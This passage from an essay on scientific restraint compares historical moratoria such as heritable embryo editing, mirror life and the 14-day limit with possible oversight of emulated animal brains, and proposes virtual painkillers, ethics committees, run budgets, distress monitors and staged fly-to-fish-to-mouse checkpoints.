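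### Edited children

In heritable genome editing, scientists change the DNA of an embryo that will become a child, who can then pass the change on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to try this before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born later.

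He Jiankui and two collaborators had forged ethics documents, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known. But a single breach is enough for a prohibition to fail the children involved, who will live with the results and may pass them on.

A small team could also manage this breach. The editing tools were cheap, IVF clinics were common, and He needed only a few willing couples. He didn't have to build anything like a particle accelerator or persuade many people who might have refused.

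The legal restrictions are now under commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that 70 countries outlaw embryo editing or block it through funding rules, but that investors are backing it anyway. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, one start-up, Bootstrap Bio, planned trials in Honduras, where it might have avoided American regulations. Another, Preventive, has considered the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio and a third company, Manhattan Genomics, have since closed, but a news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes this to money troubles and internal conflict, not ethical doubts. Manhattan's co-founder, Cathy Tie, soon started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin wants to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

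Meanwhile, scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes recent work on embryos at the single-cell stage. Such research lets curious scientists study embryo editing legally, but what they learn also makes it easier for others to start a forbidden pregnancy with an edited embryo.

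### Mirror life

Most large biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants unchecked. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that building one was probably at least a decade away.

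The response was unusually quick. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several of the scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria had been trying to make them. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the campaign's organisers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to ECOticias.

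But this agreement has been tested even less than the 14-day limit had been before 2016. Mirror life does not exist yet and might become feasible in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. The range and the cost are both close to the forecasts for emulating a mouse.

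Scientists already disagree about whether to restrict early research that could lead to mirror life. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers can make them without creating anything alive. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory builds such molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Zhu and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. But a United Nations scientific board warned in March 2026, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people. If the board is right, leaving early research unrestricted will make it harder to prevent the creation of mirror organisms.

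### When restraint holds

| Restriction | Who might be harmed | Other outlets for curiosity | Force behind it | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–76 | Researchers and the public | Experiments outside the pause | Voluntary, then funding rules | None |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | The child and the mother | Animal cloning, stem cells | Law in many countries | None proven |
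| 14-day limit, law since 1990 | The embryo, if it has moral status | Animal embryos, stem-cell models of embryos | Law or guidelines | None known |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | The child and its descendants | Editing without pregnancy | Law or funding rules in about 70 countries | Three children |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Everyone | Mirror-image molecules | Mostly voluntary | None, and nobody could do it yet |
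| Emulated mice, if restricted | The mouse, if it feels | Simplified models, living mice | None yet | Nobody could do it yet |

Five cases are too few to prove what makes restraint work, and the conditions overlap. But the cases suggest which conditions help, and emulation meets some of them.

Scientists seem much more willing to hold back when they fear for their own safety. In 1974, molecular biologists could imagine being infected by their own experiments, and a mirror bacterium could kill the person who made it. Any pain an emulated mouse felt would not endanger the researchers. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would settle disputes about embryos or heritable gene editing, because people disagree about the values at stake and have little reason to compromise. Whether a simulated mouse can be wronged is a similar dispute over values.

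Scientists also hold back for the sake of others, not only out of self-interest. Cook-Deegan reports that respect for the rules protecting human research subjects "runs strong and deep", and that researchers forgo many experiments that would produce interesting data. But researchers all agree that human subjects can be hurt, and the subjects can complain. An emulated mouse may have no way of showing that it is in pain, and a critic who says it is suffering can't prove it.

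The lack of a test also makes it hard to know when a pause should end. Biologists could check whether a plasmid spread between bacteria, and they relaxed their rules when it didn't. No comparable experiment would show that an emulated mouse feels nothing. A moratorium "until we know it's safe" might therefore never formally end, and people might stop observing it once they got tired of it.

The 14-day limit suggests a partial solution to this. Embryos can't complain either, and people disagree about their moral status at least as fiercely as about software's. The limit works because an inspector can count days without settling that disagreement. A limit on simulations would need to be based on something just as easy to count.

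Restraint is also easier in a small community of experts, because colleagues notice each other's work. The 1974 letter could reach most of the people who knew how to splice genes, and rumours among blood specialists exposed Cline. Brain emulation is a small field too. Scanning a mammal's brain takes rare microscopes and a large budget, so funders could stop most attempts by refusing to pay.

None of this applies once someone releases a finished model, because a company or a wealthy hobbyist could rent the processors to run it without explaining why. The hobbyists who connected a fly's brain to video games in September 2026 did not belong to any professional body that could have asked them to wait. In this respect a finished emulation is more like heritable gene editing than mirror life, and it is even easier to use in secret, because He Jiankui needed a clinic and patients to edit embryos.

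Substitutes for whole-animal simulations are harder to assess. Simplified models can answer many questions about circuits without much risk of suffering, much as researchers can make drugs from mirror-image molecules without creating mirror bacteria. But a researcher who wants to know how a whole mouse becomes depressed may need more than a model that leaves out hormones, learning and half the brain. The other substitute is living mice, and a moratorium that pushed researchers back to them could cause more suffering than it prevented.

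Legally binding rules matter most when only a few people want to go ahead and most are content to wait. They may not have deterred He Jiankui, but they let a court punish him, and they have led later companies to look for countries with looser rules. Laws on animal research cover living animals, so a laboratory could at present legally do things to an emulated mouse that are forbidden for a living one.

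### The breaches nobody counts

An undiscovered breach looks like compliance. Ullrich's breach took months to come out, Cline's came out only because people gossiped, and He Jiankui announced his own. If these are the only three known breaches and any breach has a 50% chance of coming to light, you would expect about six in total, or 30 if the chance is 10%. Nobody knows the real chance, so the lack of known breaches is weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds, especially for the voluntary pause, when nobody was inspecting laboratories.

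A lack of known breaches is better evidence of restraint when a breach would leave traces. A cloned child might one day take a genetic test, and a scientist who grew an embryo to 20 days would presumably want to publish. But someone could torment an emulated mouse on a rented computer and then delete the file, leaving no patient or infected colleague and perhaps no record. People could therefore break a restriction on running emulations thousands of times while its supporters still believed it was working.

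Restraint also goes unrecorded when a student thinks of an experiment and drops it because it would be wrong. Berg's monkey-virus experiment is famous only because of what happened later. The known cases therefore understate both how often scientists have breached limits and how often they have held back.

### Delay, steering and prohibition

The record is good evidence that scientists will accept short delays. Researchers who badly wanted to splice genes waited for at least seven months because they knew what they were waiting for and trusted the people who asked. Cook-Deegan compares this to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and thinks they would have been much less patient with a permanent limit on their engines. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness would last much longer, until 2050. A pause of a year or two before anyone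 runs the first whole-mouse emulation, with a list of questions to answer in the meantime, would be much closer to what scientists have accepted before.

Steering has worked too. Scientists have changed how they do an experiment when someone offered them an acceptable alternative. The recombinant DNA guidelines specified which plasmids and what kind of laboratory biologists should use, and most complied. But a restriction can also steer research somewhere worse. For most of the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, the American government refused to fund research on IVF. The work moved to private clinics, where, Cook-Deegan recounts, the government could not control or even monitor it. If public funders refused to support mammalian emulation, companies might carry on with less oversight, though few of them could easily replace a billion dollars of public money.

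Permanent prohibition has the weakest historical support. The bans on cloning people seem to have held, but hardly anyone with the necessary skills wanted to break them. More people wanted to try heritable editing, and one of them did so within three years of the summit's warning. Britain may soon double the 14-day limit. None of these restrictions is old enough to show that a ban can last for a century, and emulating a mouse would probably be more useful to medicine than cloning a person.

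Lasting bans also become less suitable over time, because the people who write them can't foresee what they will cover. Cook-Deegan describes a technique for women who carry faulty mitochondria, the structures that power cells and contain a few genes of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, so that the child inherited healthy mitochondria. German legislators who banned changes to inherited DNA were thinking of gene splicing, but their wording would probably have made this treatment a crime. American officials could have allowed it by revising a guideline. A law against "simulating a mammalian brain" might similarly stop someone from modelling how a seizure crosses a patch of cortex, yet allow a system that suffers but doesn't resemble any mammal.

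## Ways to limit simulation without banning it

Most proposals milder than a ban would base limits on what happens to the simulated animal as well as on its species. A laboratory could run an emulated mouse if it took steps to keep the mouse from suffering and somebody checked that it had done so.

### Painkillers for an emulated mouse

Sandberg's suggestion of virtual painkillers is the simplest of these steps. In a living mouse, morphine attaches to receptors on certain neurons, which then fire less readily and release less transmitter. A programmer could copy the effect by weakening the connections those neurons make. Under the rule Shiu and colleagues used for the fly, a single spike makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Suppose a neuron that signals injury has 200 synapses on its target, so one spike is enough to make the resting target fire. If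 the virtual drug weakens those synapses by a fifth, they have the effect of 160, and one spike is no longer enough. Several spikes close together might still make the target fire, much as a real painkiller can dull severe pain without ending it.

The virtual drug would work instantly and couldn't damage the mouse's liver, but the programmer would have to know which connections to weaken. Neuroscientists know fairly well how signals of injury travel from the skin to the brain, but less about what makes those signals unpleasant. In 2019 a team at Stanford worked with living mice and silenced a group of neurons in a brain region called the amygdala. The mice still jerked their paws away from painful stimuli, but spent less time licking the paw or trying to escape. If those neurons produce the unpleasantness, silencing them would be kinder than blocking the jerk, which might only hide the pain.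 But nobody has a complete list of such neurons.

Developers could avoid some of the guesswork by scanning an animal that never felt pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain because their gene for one sodium channel doesn't work, and researchers have bred mice with the same defect. A team could check an emulation of such a mouse against the living one. If the team deleted circuits from an emulation by hand instead, it would have no matching animal to check against. But these mice also can't smell, because smell needs the same channel, and they can still be frightened or hungry.

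Many experiments on simulated animals would work almost as well without pain. Laboratories already give living mice painkillers after surgery, and a study of how mice recognise shapes doesn't require them to feel pain. Researchers often teach mice with a mild electric shock, but they could sometimes use a drop of sugar water instead.

Other research has to cause a bad state, such as pain or stress, in order to study it. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, argues that developing some therapies may require inducing stress in brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, as studies of stress already do in animals. The same would apply to an emulated mouse with depression or chronic pain. Virtual painkillers are therefore a good rule for incidental pain, but they would not help much in the experiments that would hurt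 most.

### Running only part of a brain

A team studying how a seizure crosses the cortex can simulate the cortex without the rest of the brain. This should be safer than simulating a whole mouse, but which parts are safe depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Farahany and Seth (2026) explain in *Xenocortical mice* that most theories give the cortex a central role in mammals, while some hold that the brainstem and other deep structures are enough for basic experiences. If the latter are right, a team that left out the cortex as a precaution might still simulate the part that suffers. A small patch of cortex with no deep structures attached is unlikely to be conscious on either view.

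Researchers also join parts. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Hank Greely notes that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that people are fairly sure mice feel pain. Software is even easier to join. Eon Systems built its virtual fly largely from parts that other teams had published. If one laboratory released a simulated cortex and another released the deep structures, a third could connect them without simulating any new part of the brain. Approving each part separately would not address the risks of connecting them, so a laboratory should need new approval for the combination.

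### Avoiding systems of disputed status

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a policy of the "excluded middle", under which developers should avoid creating AI systems if it is unclear whether they deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. Developers can still make systems that clearly don't deserve it and use them as tools, or make systems that clearly do and treat them accordingly. A disputed system is risky to treat either way, because people who protect it like a person may sacrifice real human interests for a machine that feels nothing, and people who use it as a tool may enslave or kill someone who deserves human-like consideration.

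Taken literally, the policy doesn't cover an emulated mouse, because hardly anyone thinks a mouse deserves the same consideration as a human. Someone could extend it to moral status of any kind. It would then allow today's fly models but forbid emulated mice. Better engineering wouldn't change that, since a supporter of integrated information theory would doubt that even a perfect emulation felt anything. The extended policy would amount to a ban until philosophers agreed about consciousness, which they may never do.

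A weaker, more practical version is to build models no closer to the disputed zone than the research question requires. Shiu and colleagues identified feeding neurons with a model that has no hormones and does not learn. Adding hormones or learning without a scientific reason would raise the risk for no benefit.

### Ethics committees for software

In most rich countries, laboratories need permission to experiment on a living mouse but not on an emulated one. The EU's directive on animal research and the equivalent British law protect living vertebrates and cephalopods. The American Animal Welfare Act covers only certain live or dead animals, so it doesn't cover programs. Chomanski says legislators would still have to extend the law to emulated animals. Even if they extended the American act, it might not protect an emulated mouse, because it excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use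 most.

Universities could act before legislators do by asking their existing animal committees to review emulations, using the same questions about pain, benefit and alternatives. The committees would need some new members, since a vet who can recognize a sick mouse may not know how to recognize distress in a list of firing rates.

Committees would also have to limit how long an emulation is run, which they rarely think about now. A researcher who wants 100 live mice has to justify the number, and breeding more takes weeks. For an emulation, the committee could approve a budget of simulated time, such as 2,000 runs of one minute, and the computer could block any further runs. This limit is about as easy to check as the age of an embryo. The block would fail if the researcher copied the file to another machine, so the budget should be a condition of having the file.

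Chomanski doubts that review boards would protect emulations. Some studies of the boards that oversee research on people are very critical, and others find no workable way to measure how well the boards do. That is a reason to test the boards, but not a strong reason to do without them, because they could be preventing a lot of harm that nobody has measured well. A more serious limitation is that a university committee reviews only the university's own research, so no committee would have seen the plans of the hobbyists who put a simulated fly brain into video games.

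### Protection that an emulation could buy

Chomanski's own proposal begins with vulnerability, as defined by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. You are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to withhold it. An emulated person fits this definition because whoever controls the computer controls everything the emulated person needs. An emulation could therefore be made less vulnerable by ensuring that several independent people can supply what it needs, or by limiting suppliers' freedom to refuse.

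Chomanski argues that good intentions are not enough to protect emulations, since most people put their own interests first. Licensing creators, inspecting them and punishing the cruel ones would help in principle, but most inspectors and licensing officials would put their own interests first too. Creators who stood to gain money or prestige would also try to capture the licensing body. On inspections, Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Chomanski therefore wants arrangements that make protecting emulations profitable.

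Competition could help protect humanlike emulations. Those able to work could spend some of their income on a protection agency. If the agency did a bad job, they could switch to a rival, and rivals would look for badly treated emulations because each one is a possible customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes.

This might work for an emulated accountant whose rights are already secure, but it probably wouldn't help Emma, the emulated worker in Bradley and Saad's story. Her company could keep her from contacting an agency, or edit her until she didn't want one. The early, confused versions of her couldn't sign a contract. Someone would first have to give emulations the right to own money and to leave, and enforce those rights, which is much of what the agencies were supposed to do.

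Chomanski accepts that the scheme would fail for emulated animals, because a mouse can't hire anyone. Instead, other people could sue on the mouse's behalf and keep some of the damages. Creators would then fear lawsuits, and outsiders would have a reason to look for abuse. But outsiders would also have a reason to hope that abuse occurs. Chomanski thinks the creators' insurers might help control this incentive.

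Nobody can prove to a judge that an emulated mouse suffered, though. Suits would be more practical if they concerned something a court could check, such as whether the laboratory ran a forbidden procedure or exceeded its permitted number of runs. Chomanski's idea would then be a way to enforce rules that someone else had written.

### Limits by species or fidelity

The simplest such rule would require special permission to emulate certain animals. It could start with those that existing law protects. The EU's directive on animal research covers fish larvae once they can feed themselves, which for a zebrafish is about five days after fertilisation. An emulation of a larval zebrafish could therefore be the first emulation of an animal that the law protects when it is alive. This limit would not cover insects, but that may change. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) observe in *Sacrificing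 Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take the possibility of insect sentience seriously.

Limits on simulation could depend on fidelity rather than species, because species is a crude guide to what a program does. Under a species rule, the Allen Institute's simulated cortex counts as a mouse, but an excellent emulation of a fly, with hunger and learning, might be more worrying.

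There is no agreed scale for the fidelity of emulations and uploads. Eon announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying it and would ask others to comment, but the company does not appear to have published one by early December. A shared scale would be useful, at least to settle arguments about what counts as an upload, but a company that promotes uploading should not have the final say on it.

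Even a fair scale of accuracy wouldn't measure moral risk. One model might have near-perfect wiring and vision but no lasting wants, while another might have rough wiring but feel fear and learn from injury. They could get the same overall score, but the second would need much more protection. A regulator would do better to list the features that trigger review, such as learning from harmful events, internal states like hunger, or circuits for pain. Developers might switch one of these features off before an inspection. Because a half-working emulation could also suffer, the rule would have to apply as soon as a team adds a listed feature, even if it doesn't work yet.

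### Stopping, storing and deleting

A committee that limits how much distress an emulated mouse may suffer could have the software enforce the limit. The program would compare the mouse's brain activity with patterns recorded from living mice in distress, and pause the run if they matched. The check would have to be automatic, because if the mouse runs 100 times faster than real time, a technician who takes one minute to notice a problem has allowed 100 minutes of pain.

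It's less obvious whether the laboratory should then delete the paused mouse or store it. Storing one mouse is affordable, but 10,000 runs at one or two terabytes each would fill 10,000 to 20,000 one-terabyte drives. A laboratory could save space by keeping only the original file and a record of each run's inputs and random numbers. But restoring a particular mouse from that record would mean repeating everything that had happened to it, including the pain. A laboratory that intended to revive its mice without repeating their pain would therefore have to store each paused mouse in full.

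Anyone who steals the stored files of a simulated mouse can run it. If a laboratory can't guard those files for decades, deleting a paused mouse is probably kinder than keeping it, though people who think a painless death wrongs a mouse will disagree.

Deleting a humanlike emulation could mean killing someone, so a laboratory shouldn't start one unless it can pay to keep it running. A Gizmodo writer reporting on a talk by Sandberg recalled proposing rights for humanlike emulations in 2010, including the right not to be shut down against their will and the right not to be experimented on. The second right would leave neuroscientists little reason to make one.

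### Looking for the threshold

All these rules would be easier to write if people knew where feeling begins. Researchers who work with brain organoids face the same problem, which McKeown describes as a dilemma. They could try to create conscious tissue on purpose, find out what made it conscious and keep later organoids below that threshold, though a few organoids might suffer to spare many others. Or they could carry on with medical research without looking for the threshold, and risk crossing it unknowingly.

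McKeown would let research continue even if an organoid became conscious. Treatments will need increasingly realistic tissue, often several organoids joined into an "assembloid", and some will need tissue under stress. McKeown admits that this position puts human welfare first and could be criticized as speciesist.

The argument shows that knowing the threshold wouldn't make all useful research harmless, but the knowledge could still help laboratories protect tissue in experiments that don't require stress. The greater difficulty is that researchers searching for the threshold would have to recognise consciousness when they created it. An organoid can't report anything, and nobody has a test that works without a report.

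Emulation eases the dilemma a little, because researchers can look for consciousness without looking for pain. They could study an emulated mouse that was warm, fed and free to explore. If it turned out to be conscious, its experiences might be quite pleasant. Metzinger would still object, since he opposes knowingly risking artificial consciousness of any kind, and good conditions for the finished mouse wouldn't protect the faulty versions that came before it. But this is a better experiment than one that looks for feeling by causing injury.

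### Mice with human brain tissue

On 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study that made these questions urgent for living animals. They bred mice that lacked about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory. Soon after the mice were born, the team put four human cortical organoids into the empty space. Three months later, human tissue made up about 92% of the cortex by volume in seven mice the team measured.

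The human tissue seemed to affect how the mice behaved. Mice with transplants, like ordinary mice, remembered which part of a maze they had just explored, while mice with an empty space did not. When the team deprived the animals of oxygen, only those with transplants developed trouble walking, so mice with transplants could be useful for studying cerebral palsy. Scientists disagree about how significant these results are. Moritz Helmstaedter, a connectomics researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, thinks nobody can yet tell whether the tissue reproduces properties of the human brain or only resembles it superficially.

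According to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the team stopped at a limit it had set itself, when the human cells were about six months old and before they could form a connection that researchers on human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. Nita Farahany, a law professor who served unpaid on the project's outside ethics board, agreed with stopping there but told NPR that the limit itself was open to question.

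One reason, according to her article with Seth, is that six months is a plausible lower bound for consciousness in a human fetus, but the tissue was growing inside a mouse, and the two timetables don't match. The transplants already had substantial connections with the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, although they lacked other cells that such a network needs. Farahany and Seth think these mice may well have no conscious experience, because activity crossed the transplants in slow waves like those in fetal tissue. They are less confident of this for older transplants, or under theories that give deep brain structures a larger role. The mice also avoided the centre of a dark chamber more than either comparison group did, which researchers usually read as a sign of anxiety.

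*When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) argues that a mouse's sentience can change as the transplant matures, rather than being a fixed property of the species. The mouse might suffer more, suffer as before while losing the usual ways of showing it, or have experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. All three groups of mice pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, but a reflex doesn't reveal how pain feels. Lavazza wants researchers to reassess the animals repeatedly and committees to be able to pause or stop the work.

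Louisiana makes it a crime to create a nonhuman life form whose brain comes wholly or mainly from human neural tissue, and Arizona has a nearly identical law. Both exempt transplants into animals that are no longer embryos, apparently because legislators expected later transplants to stay small. The Stanford team could produce a mostly human cortex within this exemption by first clearing out the mouse's own cortex.

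An emulated mouse could keep changing in the same way. If a team adds hormones in March and learning in June, it has a different animal by July, and the approval it received in January hardly applies. A limit based on a convenient marker, such as the number of neurons, could also become irrelevant once someone found a way to do more with fewer. A committee should therefore review each major addition, much as Lavazza would have it reassess the mouse as the transplant grows.

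### From fly to fish to mouse

Farahany and Seth note that the evidence a committee needs can come only from creating the animals it is worried about. They suggest going in small steps, with checkpoints that everyone agrees on beforehand. They wrote about transplants, but the idea suits simulation well because modellers already plan to work up from small animals.

| Before moving from | The team should show that | It should not go ahead if |
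|---|---|---|
| Fly to larval fish | Its fly model predicts how hungry, fed and injured flies behave in experiments it has never seen | The model succeeds only because engineers trained the body, or fails when the fly's internal state changes |
| Larval fish to mouse | Its monitor detects distress and relief in living fish, then finds the same patterns in the emulation | The monitor misses distress in versions that can't move, or painkillers work on the fish but not on the emulation |

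The second row could be put into practice with zebrafish. Biologists have found that the larvae swim less in dilute acid, and recover some of their activity if the water also contains a painkiller. A team could model the drug's effect on individual receptors and see whether the emulated fish recovers too. To test whether the monitor can detect distress when there is no behaviour to observe, the team could first paralyse living fish, a routine step in brain recording, and check whether the monitor still responds to the acid. Testing the emulation would mean briefly exposing it to something that might hurt, but a few short runs on a fish are a small risk compared with finding out the same thing from thousands of mice.

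Passing these tests would show that if the emulated fish can suffer, its makers have a good chance of noticing and know how to help. That is a reasonable condition for moving on to an animal that almost certainly suffers when alive. The tests wouldn't prove whether the fish felt anything, so someone who thinks software can't feel would be no more worried than before.

Existing committees are not well placed to judge such steps alone. Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which reports on a meeting of 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar, notes that university boards evaluate one protocol at a time and that no international body monitors the field. The participants wanted decentralised oversight, with guidance updated as the science develops, and wanted funders and journals to ask for proof of ethical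 review. Patient advocates said they didn't want the research to slow down. For a step from fish to mouse, the panel should also include people who study pain in animals and have no stake in emulation, because the emulation field is so small that its members would mostly be judging their friends' work.

The panel should write down what would count as failure before it sees the results. Otherwise it may find reasons to approve a nearly finished billion-dollar mouse emulation, just as pressure to relax the 14-day limit on embryo research grew once scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Its strongest power would be control over data. A funder can require a laboratory to keep a fish emulation on controlled computers until the panel approves the next step, but once the file is public, hobbyists can add the missing features.
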